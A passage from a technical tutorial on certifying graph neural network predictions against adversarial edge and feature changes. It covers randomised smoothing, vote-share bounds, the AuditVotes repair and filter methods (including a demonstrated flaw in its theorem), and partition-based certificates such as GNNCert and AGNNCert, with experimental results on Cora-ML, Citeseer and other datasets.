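|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one the attacker deleted | 0 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 6 |
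| Both or neither | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Only the one the attacker added | 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1/6 |

If $p = 0.95$, the worst-case classifier assigns all of the first two regions to $y$, which together have clean probability 0.92. It takes the remaining 0.03 from the third region, where the attack multiplies probability by six. The total after the attack is $0.08 + 0.44 + 0.18 = 0.70$, so the prediction is certified. The smallest $p$ that gives a certificate is just over 0.90.

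The amount of calculation depends on the size of the attack, not the size of the graph. An earlier method for equal flip probabilities could need close to the square of the number of node pairs in regions. On images, the new method gave the same certificates in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

The result also doesn't depend on which edges the attacker changes. Two nodes with the same vote have the same certified radii, so the defender can calculate them once and reuse them. But this generality makes the certificates conservative, because the proof treats an edge far from the target as if it could do as much damage as one that touches it. The proof also doesn't use anything known about how GNNs work, including the tendency of neighbouring nodes to get similar predictions.

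### Using the runner-up's share

With more than two classes, the condition $\rho > 0.5$ is stricter than necessary, because the votes against the winning class may be divided among several rivals. Bojchevski and colleagues give a second certificate that uses both the winner's share $p_A$ and the runner-up's share $p_B$. For noise that only deletes edges, it reduces to

$$p_A - p_B > p_-^{-r_a} - 1 \;\text{ for additions}, \qquad p_A - p_B > 1 - p_-^{\,r_d} \;\text{ for deletions}$$

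Suppose the winner has 70% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and $p_- = 0.8$. The two-class rule certifies one addition or two deletions. The lead of 0.6 is enough to certify two additions, which need 0.56, or four deletions, which need 0.59, but not four additions, which need 1.44.

### Estimating the vote

There are too many possible copies to run the base classifier on all of them, so the defender estimates $p$ from a random sample (Monte Carlo sampling).

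1. Draw a small set of copies and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Draw $N$ new copies and count the votes $N_y$ for that class. Reusing the first set would bias the count, because the class may have won there partly by luck.
3. Calculate a lower bound on $p$. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of getting $N_y$ or more votes is exactly $\alpha$. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, write it as the $\alpha$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $N_y$ and $N - N_y + 1$.
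4. Use the lower bound in place of $p$ in the certificate.

The true $p$ is at least as large as the bound with probability $1-\alpha$, and a larger $p$ never weakens the certificate, so the guarantee for each individual prediction holds with a confidence of at least $1-\alpha$. If a defender certifies 1,000 predictions with $\alpha = 0.01$, on average up to ten of the bounds may be too high, although a certificate can still be true when its bound is wrong.

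More copies give a tighter bound. With $\alpha = 0.001$, 90 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of 0.775, while 9,000 out of 10,000 give 0.890. At $p_- = 0.8$, only the larger sample is enough to certify two additions. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper on smoothing for GNNs, uses 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$.

Even a unanimous vote gives a bound of $\alpha^{1/N}$, slightly below 1. With 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this limits the two-class certificate at $p_- = 0.8$ to 29 deletions. Using a million copies and $\alpha = 0.01$ raises that limit to 51, but the limit of three additions stays the same however many copies are sampled.

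The certificate that uses the runner-up's share needs bounds for all $C$ classes at once, so each bound has to hold with confidence $1-\alpha/C$, which makes it a little looser. Bojchevski and colleagues found that this certificate was still better in most cases, but the simpler one was better at some large radii.

If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the two-class rule gives no certificate even for an unchanged graph. The smoothed classifier can then abstain, returning no prediction. Abstaining is also useful after an attack. The certificate guarantees that the original class keeps its majority over all possible copies, but that majority may be as small as 50.1%, so a vote over a few hundred copies could go the wrong way by chance. A classifier that abstains when the vote is too close will usually give no answer in such a case instead of a wrong one.

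### What the experiments certified

Bojchevski and colleagues tested a GCN, a GAT and APPNP on Cora-ML and PubMed, training each on 20 labelled nodes per class. They also added the noise during training, because the votes are reliable only if the base classifier works well on noisy graphs. For each certificate they used 1,000 noisy copies of the graph to pick the class and a million to estimate its share of the votes, with $\alpha = 0.01$. Certifying all the test nodes for a GCN on Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

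Some of the experiments certified predictions against changes to edges, and others against changes to node features, which here are the words in each paper. The method is the same, with a matrix of words in place of the adjacency matrix. The feature experiments show most clearly why the two noise probabilities should differ. The table gives the average number of words that an attacker could delete or add without changing a GCN's smoothed prediction:

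| Noise on the features | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| $p_- = 0.1$, $p_+ = 0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row matches the calculation for deletion-only noise, which allows at most three additions at $p_- = 0.8$. Adding a few random words removes that limit, because the clean input can then produce copies that contain the attacker's words. It also reduces the number of certified deletions.

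Predictions were harder to certify against edge changes than against feature changes, and hardest to certify against added edges. Bojchevski and colleagues attribute this to the low degree of most nodes. APPNP had the best certificates for edge changes, while GAT had the best for feature changes. The share of nodes certified against deletions rose substantially when the noise only deleted edges. When the attacker could change both edges and features, the certificates were slightly weaker than for either alone. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models was really robust, especially to edge changes.

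Smoothing did better in two other edge experiments. On Cora-ML, it certified far more nodes against edge deletions than an earlier method designed for PPNP and similar models, but the comparison covered only 50 nodes and was between a smoothed model and an unsmoothed one. In the other, Bojchevski and colleagues classified 188 chemical compounds by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. With $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.2$, they certified a high share of the compounds against both additions and deletions. A molecule has few atoms, so even this much noise adds only a few edges to each atom.

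In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) measured the gap between added and deleted edges by applying the same method to Cora-ML with $p_- = 0.4$, $p_+ = 0.001$, 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.05$. The table shows the average certified radius over correctly classified nodes and each base classifier's accuracy on the clean graph.

| Model | Certified additions | Certified deletions | Accuracy |
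|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| GAT | 0.09 | 5.02 | 80.6% |
| APPNP | 0.47 | 5.53 | 84.1% |
| GCN that prunes edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| Soft Medoid, most robust version | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

The noise settings explain much of the gap. Under the two-class rule, these settings require about 80% of the votes to certify one deletion and 99.92% to certify one addition. For an addition, at most three of the 10,000 copies can vote for another class. An edge that the attacker adds remains in 60% of the copies, so the proof depends on the small chance that the noise would have added the same edge to the clean graph.

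Geisler and colleagues' own defence, the Soft Medoid, replaces the usual sum over neighbours with a weighted average that gives little weight to neighbours whose vectors are far from the rest. They combined it with a method that links nodes to others beyond their direct neighbours, so that there are more vectors to compare in each average. This more than tripled the number of added edges certified for the GCN, but that number still averaged less than one. Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes, a defence designed against known attacks, gave almost no certified additions.

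The large deletion radii are less impressive than they look because the average node in Cora-ML has only 5.7 neighbours. Many of these predictions would stay the same even if the paper lost all its links and the GCN could use only the paper's own words. Some of the certified predictions may therefore be over-robust.

These results may also be optimistic for nodes that the model hasn't seen. Lai and colleagues, who ran their own tests inductively, note that existing certified models, including the 2020 one, mainly use transductive learning. The proof remains valid for a model that has memorised the clean graph, but votes that are stable on familiar nodes may not be stable on new ones.

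### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the base classifier puts every paper in the same class, every vote is unanimous and every prediction is certified, including the wrong ones. Geisler and colleagues therefore count only nodes that are both certified and correctly classified. The share of all nodes that meet both conditions at a given radius is the *certified accuracy* at that radius.

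The same useless classifier shows that a prediction without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. No edge change can affect its answer, yet at $p_- = 0.8$ with deletion-only noise the defender can't certify it against four additions. The proof uses only the votes, so it must hold for any base classifier that gives the same votes, including one whose answers the new edges would change.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the base classifier. If a defender certifies the smoothed model but then saves time by running the base GNN once on the full graph, that prediction has no guarantee. Geisler and colleagues therefore tested their base classifiers separately with actual attacks.

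The usual certificate also assumes that the base classifier stays fixed, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. Wang and colleagues extend the method to poisoning by treating training and prediction as a single function. The defender trains a new classifier on each random copy of the graph and takes a vote among them, so 10,000 copies require 10,000 training runs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes certificates against poisoning as largely unexplored, in contrast to the progress on evasion. It derives its own certificates by splitting up the training data instead of sampling noise.

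Attackers can also use certificates. Wang and colleagues calculated the certified radius of each node and modified existing attacks to focus on nodes with small radii, which are the easiest to misclassify. This made evasion and poisoning attacks substantially more effective.

### When the graph may already be under attack

The calculations so far start from a clean graph that an attacker then alters. In practice, the defender may have only the altered graph. The proof still applies, because it covers every graph within the stated radii of the observed one. If the clean graph is among them, it has the same smoothed prediction as the observed graph.

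Additions and deletions swap roles when the graph has already been attacked. If a fraudster has added three edges, the defender would have to delete three to recover the clean graph, so the relevant radius is $r_d = 3$, calculated on the observed graph. At $p_- = 0.8$, certifying this radius needs 74.4% of the votes, while certifying a clean graph in advance against three additions needs 97.7%. Bojchevski and colleagues consider deletion certificates particularly useful because attackers in many applications can add edges more easily than remove them.

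For the bank, such a certificate would mean that up to three fraudulent payments had not changed the account's classification. It would not show that the classification was correct, or that it would stay the same after three more payments next week. The bank also has to assume a limit on the number of edges already added, because it can't determine that number from the observed graph.

An attacker can also try to remove certificates instead of changing predictions. *EvA*, the search-based attack from the section on adversarial training, calculates the vote share that a certificate requires, then searches for edge flips that push as many nodes as possible below it. The experiment used Cora-ML and an adversarially trained GPRGNN, with $p_- = 0.4$, $p_+ = 0.001$ and certificates for three deletions. *EvA* reports that changing 5% of the edges reduced certified accuracy below the accuracy of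 a network that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only its predictions on labelled nodes would not have noticed the attack.

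## Choosing the noise and recovering accuracy

Stronger noise makes a vote harder for an attacker to overturn, but also gives the base classifier worse graphs. The defender controls this trade-off through the deletion probability $p_-$ and the addition probability $p_+$.

### Setting the two probabilities

If the defender only worries about deletions, $p_+$ can stay at zero. Certifying 20 deletions then requires the winning class to get more than 99.4% of the votes at $p_- = 0.8$, or more than 93.9% at $p_- = 0.9$. Additions are harder to certify. Certifying 20 of them with noise that only deletes edges requires $p_-$ to be above 0.966, and a paper in Cora-ML would then keep only 0.2 of its 5.7 links on average.

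The alternative is to add random edges too. The table applies the two-class rule from the previous section to Cora-ML with $p_- = 0.6$, so each paper keeps 2.3 of its real links on average.

| $p_+$ | Random links per paper | Votes needed for 1 addition | For 5 additions | For 20 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.3% | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 83.3% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
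| 0.1 | 280 | 75.0% | 95.3% | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 561 | 66.7% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| 0.4 | 1,121 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, any majority certifies any number of added edges, because $p_- + p_+ = 1$. A real edge survives with probability 0.4 and a false one appears with the same probability, so the noisy copies contain no information about the original graph. The certificate is valid but worthless, because the attacker's changes can't affect predictions that don't depend on the original edges. At $p_+ = 0.2$, a real edge is twice as likely to appear in a copy as a false one, but false edges outnumber real ones by about 250 to 1.

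Lai and colleagues point out that the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy drops below 50% at $p_+ = 0.1$. With $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, they measured 14.0% for a smoothed GCN on Cora-ML and 14.7% on Citeseer, which has six classes. Deletion-only noise with $p_- = 0.8$ reduced accuracy far less, to 78.1% on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer.

Bojchevski and colleagues suggest making both probabilities as high as possible while the smoothed classifier stays about as accurate as the base classifier. This works well for noise on node features. In their Cora-ML experiments, randomly adding and removing words changed a GCN's accuracy by at most two percentage points, and sometimes improved it. With edges, much less noise can be added before accuracy drops. A defender can therefore use the table to rule out settings that could never certify the chosen budget, train a model at each remaining setting,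 and compare the models' accuracy on validation nodes.

### How many copies to draw

The required share of votes also determines the smallest useful sample. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower bound on the winner's share is $\alpha^{1/N}$, so certifying a prediction that needs a share $p^*$ takes at least

$$N > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log p^*}$$

copies. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this is about 310 copies for 20 additions at $p_+ = 0.2$, and about 28,000 at $p_+ = 0.1$. Certifying 20 deletions at $p_- = 0.8$ takes about 1,200.

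These minimums assume a unanimous vote. If the threshold is 97.8% and the winner's true share is 98.5%, the defender needs about 4,000 copies to show that the share is above the threshold. Halving the gap between the share and the threshold roughly quadruples that number. If the true share is below the threshold, no number of copies is enough.

The time and memory needed for each copy depend on the noise. Lai and colleagues ran 10,000 copies of Cora-ML in 21 seconds with deletion-only noise, but needed nine and a half minutes at $p_+ = 0.2$ because the graphs were so dense. A million copies at that setting would take about 16 hours. On PubMed, the same noise adds nearly 39 million edges to a graph that has 44,338, and the unmodified GCN ran out of memory.

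### Training on noisy graphs

A GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph learns to average over about six neighbours, most of them in the same class. Its votes will be inaccurate and inconsistent on noisy copies of the graph, where nodes have hundreds of mostly unrelated neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues found that adding the noise during training consistently increased the share of predictions they could certify. Using one noisy copy per training step worked best. Averaging over as many as 100 copies, to imitate the final vote, gave no further improvement.

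The noise in training doesn't have to match the noise at prediction time exactly, because the certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) hid the features of randomly chosen nodes. They got a better balance of accuracy and robustness when the probability of hiding a node's features was 0.1 lower in training than at prediction time. Equal noise is a sensible starting point, and the defender can then tune the training noise on validation nodes.

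### Repairing each copy before classification

AuditVotes, which Lai and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, keeps the strong noise but repairs each noisy copy before the base classifier uses it. The repair uses only node features. For every pair of nodes it computes a similarity score, and it has three versions:

- **JacAug** uses the same measure of shared words as DropCONN and needs no training.
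- **FAEAug** trains a small network to turn each node's features into a vector $z$, so that $\sigma(z_u \cdot z_v)$ predicts whether nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked. Here $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability.
- **SimAug** learns several sets of weights for the features. It computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' weighted features under each set and averages the results.

FAEAug and SimAug learn from edges in the training graph and ten times as many unlinked node pairs. They can then score nodes that were not in that graph.

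The repair removes an edge from the noisy copy if its similarity is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and adds a missing edge if its similarity is above a second threshold $\xi$. Lai and colleagues set the thresholds from the expected amount of noise. On the full Cora-ML graph with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, the noise adds about 788,000 edges and deletes about 4,800, so the thresholds are meant to reverse roughly that many changes. The similarity scores don't depend on the noise, so the defender computes them only once.

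The original certificate holds for any base classifier, so it remains valid when the repair is added. The repair and the GNN together take a noisy graph and return a class, so they count as one classifier, provided that the repair uses only the noisy graph and information the attacker can't change.

The two thresholds also explain why the repair makes predictions stable. When $\xi$ is higher than $\tau$, the repair always links pairs with a similarity above $\xi$ and never links pairs at or below $\tau$. An attacker's edge change can therefore affect the result only if the pair's similarity lies between the two thresholds. The more pairs fall outside that range, the closer the model comes to using a graph built entirely from features.

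The repaired graphs are consistent with this. On Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues measured homophily of 0.85 in the original graph, 0.17 after the noise and 0.92 after SimAug's repair. The repaired graph was more homophilous than the original, so SimAug did more than restore the missing citations.

### Counting only confident votes

Conf, the second part of AuditVotes, discards a vote if the base classifier gives its chosen class a probability at or below a threshold $\theta$. The smoothed classifier then picks the class with the most remaining votes. Lai and colleagues found that confident predictions were more often correct, so removing the less confident ones should make the vote more consistent.

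The old certificate doesn't cover this step because the attacker may change which copies pass the filter. Lai and colleagues therefore give a new theorem for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. The calculation is the same as before, except that it uses shares of the accepted votes instead of shares of all votes.

However, the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the attacker can add one edge, with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$. The base classifier votes for class A on copies without that edge and for class B on copies with it. The filter accepts 50% of the votes for A and 80% of the votes for B.

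| Share of all copies | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edge | 80% | 60% |
| Accepted votes for A | 40% | 30% |
| With the edge | 20% | 40% |
| Accepted votes for B | 16% | 32% |

On the clean graph, A wins with 71% of the accepted votes, and the theorem certifies the prediction against one added edge. But on the attacked graph, B wins by 32 to 30. The proof is wrong because it takes vote shares among accepted copies but weights each region by its share of all copies, which assumes that the filter accepts the same proportion of copies in every region.

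The defender can fix this by counting each rejected vote as a vote for an extra class, so that shares are again measured against the full number of copies. The filter is then part of the base classifier, and the ordinary runner-up certificate applies. In the example, A starts with 40% and B with 16%. In the worst case, the attack leaves A with 30% and B with 32%, so the prediction correctly gets no certificate.

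The published figures that include the filter therefore lack a valid proof, although many of the predictions may still be stable. The figures for the repair alone rely on the old certificate and aren't affected.

### Results by configuration

The table shows Lai and colleagues' results for a GCN on Citeseer. They used $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$ against additions, and deletion-only noise with $p_- = 0.8$ against deletions.

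| Configuration | Clean accuracy, addition setting | Certified for 20 additions | Clean accuracy, deletion setting | Certified for 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Conf only | 14.7% | 14.7% | 74.8% | 61.3% |
| JacAug | 70.4% | 48.6% | 69.5% | 58.2% |
| JacAug + Conf | 72.4% | 38.9% | 66.3% | 58.9% |
| FAEAug | 69.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
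| FAEAug + Conf | 69.7% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| SimAug | 70.9% | 70.9% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
| SimAug + Conf | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 65.9% |

Against additions, nearly all the improvement came from the repair. SimAug raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%, and the full system raised certified accuracy from 14.7% to 72.6%. The filter added 1.7 points, or about seven papers in the test set. Its threshold in these experiments was only 0.2, and with six classes the most likely class always has a probability of at least 0.167, so the filter could reject only the least certain votes. With PubMed's three classes it could not reject any, and the results were the same with and without it.

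The filter mattered more against deletions, where its threshold was 0.5. On its own, it raised certified accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%, so the faulty theorem is a bigger problem for the deletion figures. SimAug wasn't always the best repair. On Cora-ML with 20 deletions, JacAug reached 69.0% and SimAug 66.7%, both with the filter.

The repair added almost no running time. On Cora-ML, ordinary smoothing at $p_+ = 0.2$ took 9 minutes 46 seconds including training. The full system with SimAug took slightly less, 9 minutes 39 seconds, because the repaired graphs were sparser. Scoring every pair of nodes is impractical for very large graphs, so on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, Lai and colleagues scored only the pairs within a random 2.5% of the nodes.

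The certified results lack the comparison with a network that ignores the recorded edges, which would be the most informative one. That network's certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy at every radius, without noise or voting. SimAug's certified accuracy on Citeseer was also the same for 0 and 20 additions. If a classifier using only the papers' words were about 70% accurate on the same split, AuditVotes would have gained little from the citations.

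### When features are weak or under attack

AuditVotes depends on features that indicate which nodes belong together, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair helps less when features are missing or uninformative. On Actor, a heterophilous graph, FAEAug raised clean accuracy from 29.6% with ordinary smoothing to 30.1%, and certified accuracy for 20 deletions from 18.5% to 23.6%. The paper's text gives the last figure as 27.56%, which is the relative improvement.

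Attacks on features are a more serious problem. If a fraudster changes his account's spending pattern, he changes its similarity to every other account, which changes the repair in every noisy copy. The edge certificate only compares graphs with the same features, so it gives no guarantee against this attack, even if he adds no edges.

The defender could also add noise to the features and use the joint certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues, which sets separate budgets for edges and features. The defender would then have to recompute the similarity scores for each copy, which would remove much of the method's speed advantage. Noisy features would also make the repair less accurate. For feature attacks, Lai and colleagues suggest a different kind of certificate, which divides the nodes into fixed groups so that a malicious node's features appear in only some of the votes.

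### Other ways to improve the trade-off

Message-interception smoothing, from Scholten and colleagues' paper, gives stronger guarantees against distant attacks by using the structure of the graph, which the ordinary certificate ignores. The attacker here can rewrite all the features of a few nodes but can't change edges. The defender randomly deletes edges with probability $p_d$ and hides each node's features with probability $p_a$. An attacked node can influence the target only if its features are visible and at least one path to the target survives. For an attacked node $w$, the probability of this in a two-layer GNN is

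$$\Delta_w = (1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{q}\left(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right]$$

where $q$ runs over the paths of at most two edges from $w$ to the target, and $|q|$ is the number of edges in the path. With $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$, which Scholten and colleagues used on Cora-ML, a direct neighbour gets through in 14% of the copies. A node two steps away with a single path gets through in 10%. The prediction has a certificate if the winner leads the runner-up by more than twice the probability that any attacked node gets through. A unanimous vote could therefore withstand four attacked neighbours, or six attacked nodes at two steps.

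In a separate test on Cora-ML, these certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 copies, which took 17 seconds. Bojchevski and colleagues' million copies took up to 25 minutes. But the two methods certify robustness to different kinds of attack. Message interception can't certify robustness to added edges unless the defender already knows where they are, because each new edge creates new paths.

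Hierarchical smoothing also suits an attacker who controls only a few nodes. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, first select each node with probability $p$ and then add noise only to the selected nodes' features. The model also receives a list of the selected nodes. If the attacker changes $r$ nodes, all of them are selected in a share $p^r$ of the copies. In the remaining share, $\Delta = 1 - p^r$, at least one attacked node shows its altered features without noise, so the proof assumes that the model gets those copies wrong. The defender applies an existing certificate to the rest, starting from a vote share of

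$$\frac{p_A-\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

where $p_A$ is the winner's original share. With $p = 0.81$, one attacked node and 95% of the votes, this is 93.8%. The existing certificate must then guarantee at least 61.7% after the attack, because 61.7% of the 81% of usable copies is half of all copies.

Scholten and colleagues tested a GAT on Cora-ML against an attacker who could delete up to 40 words from one paper. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than adding noise to every node or hiding whole nodes, and $p = 0.81$ was among the best settings. They certified only feature changes, though they expect the method could extend to edges.

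RES, or randomised edge-drop smoothing, applies deletion-only noise to contrastive models, which learn without labels. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, call an encoder robust at a node if the node's vector, after an attack, is still more similar to its matching view than to any mismatched one. During training, they drop extra edges from one of the two views. They prove that the encoder's robustness carries over to a classifier trained on its vectors. In practice, they compute the certificate from that classifier's votes, much as one would for an ordinary GNN.

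On OGB-arXiv, RES reached a certified accuracy of 43.96% for up to ten added edges. Lin and colleagues used only 200 copies per node for their certificates. But certifying ten additions requires noise that deletes more than 93% of the edges. When they deleted 99.9%, certified accuracy hardly changed with the size of the attack, as expected when the model receives so few edges. Their node experiments were transductive, so the training graph included the test papers.

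Collective certificates require no change to the model. An ordinary certificate considers each node separately, as if the attacker could spend the whole budget on every node at once. A collective certificate instead limits how many predictions a single shared budget can change. Suppose 1,000 predictions each have a certificate for five deletions, and the attacker can delete 30 edges in total. Taken separately, none of the certificates covers this attack. But suppose each deletion can affect at most 20 predictions. The attacker needs at least six deletions within range of a node to change its prediction, so the number of changed predictions is at most

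$$\frac{30 \times 20}{6} = 100$$

At least 900 predictions therefore stay the same, although the defender can't tell in advance which ones. Scholten and colleagues expect message interception to make such certificates stronger, since an attacker can't control the direct neighbours of every node at once. The counting argument relies on each edge affecting only nearby nodes, so it suits noise that only deletes edges. At $p_+ = 0.2$, random links put almost every pair of nodes in Cora-ML within two steps of each other.

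### Signs that the noise is too strong

Too much noise can split the votes. A rising share of abstentions means the base classifier often changes its answer from copy to copy. More copies will help if the winner has a small but real lead. Otherwise the defender has to reduce the noise, repair the copies or retrain the model.

If the noise hides everything useful, the base classifier may instead give every node the same class. There are then no abstentions, and certified accuracy equals that class's share of the test nodes at every radius. This probably explains why certified accuracy on Citeseer was 14.7% for both 0 and 20 additions. On AMLSim, a simulated set of bank transactions with two classes of account, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 50.9% at every radius up to 30 additions.

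The same problem can occur despite a high score when one class is much larger than the others. On T-Finance, a real transaction network, AuditVotes with FAEAug had a certified accuracy of 86.8% at every radius up to 30. If 86.8% of the test accounts were honest, a model that labelled every account honest would get the same score. Lai and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, but a bank would also need to know how many of the fraudulent accounts the model detected.

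Average radii can be misleading too. In the previous section, a smoothed GCN on Cora-ML had an average certified radius of 0.25 for additions. Radii are whole numbers, so at least three quarters of the correctly classified papers had a radius of zero. Papers with few links are the most likely to be among them. With the noise used in that test ($p_- = 0.4$, $p_+ = 0.001$), a paper with two links keeps 1.2 of them on average and gains 2.8 random ones, so 70% of its neighbours are random. For a paper with 20 links, 19% are random. A bank should therefore check the radii of accounts with few links separately, because these accounts include the new ones that a fraudster can open most easily.

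## Guarantees that need no random sampling

In randomised smoothing, the defender estimates the vote from a sample of random copies of the graph, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Splitting the graph into a fixed set of subgraphs and counting every vote removes that chance. The defender can also skip the vote and calculate directly whether any permitted attack changes a given network's prediction.

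### One edge, one vote

The first approach, certification by partition, assigns each edge to exactly one of $T$ subgraphs. A classifier predicts a class from each subgraph, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed this method for graph classification in *GNNCert*.

The defender assigns each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For an edge between nodes 12 and 57, the defender hashes the two node numbers together, divides the result by $T$ and uses the remainder to choose the subgraph. If an attacker adds or deletes this edge, only that subgraph changes. The other edges stay where they are, because their hashes depend only on their own endpoints. If the defender instead assigned edges to the subgraphs in turn, one new edge could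 move all the later ones to different subgraphs.

One edge flip can therefore change at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the winning class $a$ and gives it to the runner-up $b$, which narrows the gap by two. After $r$ flips, $a$ has at least $n_a - r$ votes and $b$ has at most $n_b + r$, so the prediction can't change if

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

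Here $\tau$ is 0 if $a$ wins a tie with $b$, and 1 if $b$ does. Xia and colleagues give ties to the lower-numbered class. With several rival classes, the defender calculates the limit for each and takes the smallest.

Suppose there are 30 subgraphs and the vote is 21 to 6, with three votes for other classes. The gap is 15, so the prediction survives seven flips however ties are broken. Seven flips leave the vote at 14 to 13 at worst, and an eighth could make it 13 to 14. The formula printed in *GNNCert* handles ties slightly differently and gives eight when $a$ wins them, which overstates the guarantee by one flip.

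The certificate covers seven flips in any mixture of additions and deletions. It needs 30 runs of the classifier and has no sampling error.

### Comparing partition with smoothing

Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert with 30 subgraphs on eight graph datasets, including molecules, proteins and online discussions. In most cases, its certified accuracy was higher than that of three methods based on random sampling. GNNCert took 8 seconds to classify the test compounds in MUTAG, a chemical dataset, compared with 25 to 48 seconds for the other methods. Those methods used 1,000 copies of each graph, and their guarantees were much weaker with only 30 copies.

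The comparison put smoothing at a disadvantage, though, because two of the three methods added or removed the edge between each pair of nodes with probability 0.3. An average graph in DD, one of the protein datasets, has 284 nodes and 716 edges, so this noise adds about 12,000 random edges. The third method kept a random 10% of the edges, which is closer to what GNNCert does.

Noise that only deletes edges would make a fairer comparison, because a random copy that keeps each edge with probability 1/30 resembles one of GNNCert's subgraphs. Suppose the winner has 70% of the votes over such copies and the runner-up 20%, as in the example above. The runner-up rule for smoothing then certifies 11 additions or 20 deletions, compared with seven flips for partition. One reason is that an attacker who faces a partition can pick edges that fall in subgraphs voting for $a$, whereas an edge added under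 smoothing appears in a random subset of the copies, whichever way they vote. But the defender needs far more than 30 copies to establish the vote shares, and the guarantee is still only probabilistic.

### More subgraphs, fewer edges in each

A certificate for $r$ flips needs a gap of at least $2r$ votes, and therefore at least $2r$ subgraphs. With ten subgraphs, for example, GNNCert can certify at most five flips. Xia and colleagues found that using more subgraphs generally made GNNCert more robust, but each subgraph then contains less of the graph. An average graph in the PROTEINS set has 73 edges, so dividing it into 30 subgraphs leaves about 2.4 edges in each. Training the classifier on such subgraphs improved the certified accuracy.

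The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the repair step from AuditVotes could restore some of the missing edges, though it would again rely on node features.

GNNCert can also divide the node features. Each subgraph then keeps all the edges but the features of only some nodes, so changing one node's features affects one vote. To cover both edge and feature changes, GNNCert combines 30 groups of edges with 30 groups of features, which gives 900 subgraphs. Each edge appears in 30 of them, so one edge flip can change 30 votes. A vote of 630 to 180 can withstand 225 changed votes, which certifies only seven edge flips.

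### Covering changes to nodes and features

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends the guarantee to attacks that change edges, nodes and features together, and to node classification as well as graph classification. It gives two ways to divide the graph.

The edge-centric version uses the same subgraphs as GNNCert. A node with no edges in a subgraph sends no messages there, so changing its features can't affect other nodes in that subgraph. A changed node with five edges can therefore influence at most five votes. The total budget is the number of edge flips plus the number of edges attached to changed, added or deleted nodes.

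An attacker who controls a well-connected node can quickly use up this budget. The node-centric version avoids this by splitting each link between $u$ and $v$ into two one-way edges, $u \to v$ and $v \to u$. It hashes only the sender, so all of a node's outgoing messages fall in one subgraph. Changing a node therefore affects at most one vote about any other node, however many links the attacker gives it.

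A flipped link changes two one-way edges, which may be in different subgraphs. In the subgraph that contains $u \to v$, node $v$ receives a different message but has no outgoing edges to pass it on, so the change affects only the prediction for $v$. In the other subgraph it affects only the prediction for $u$, so any one target loses at most one vote. If both edges are in the same subgraph, the effect can spread further, but only within that subgraph.

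Both versions use the vote-gap formula. For a node-centric vote of 21 to 6, seven changes in total are safe, such as four edge flips and three altered neighbours. The argument doesn't cover changes to the target's own features, which appear in every subgraph, so a fraudster who altered his account's spending pattern could change all the votes at once.

Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on four graphs for node classification and four sets of graphs for graph classification, followed by two larger datasets. On the node tasks, they report about 70% certified accuracy against 200 changes. On the graph tasks, they report about 60% against ten. The table shows the clean accuracy of an ordinary GCN and of the two voting versions:

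| Data | Ordinary GCN | Edge-centric | Node-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| PROTEINS | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| MUTAG | 71% | 66% | 65% |

On PROTEINS, AGNNCert certified up to 15 changes to edges and features combined, compared with seven for GNNCert's 30-by-30 style of division.

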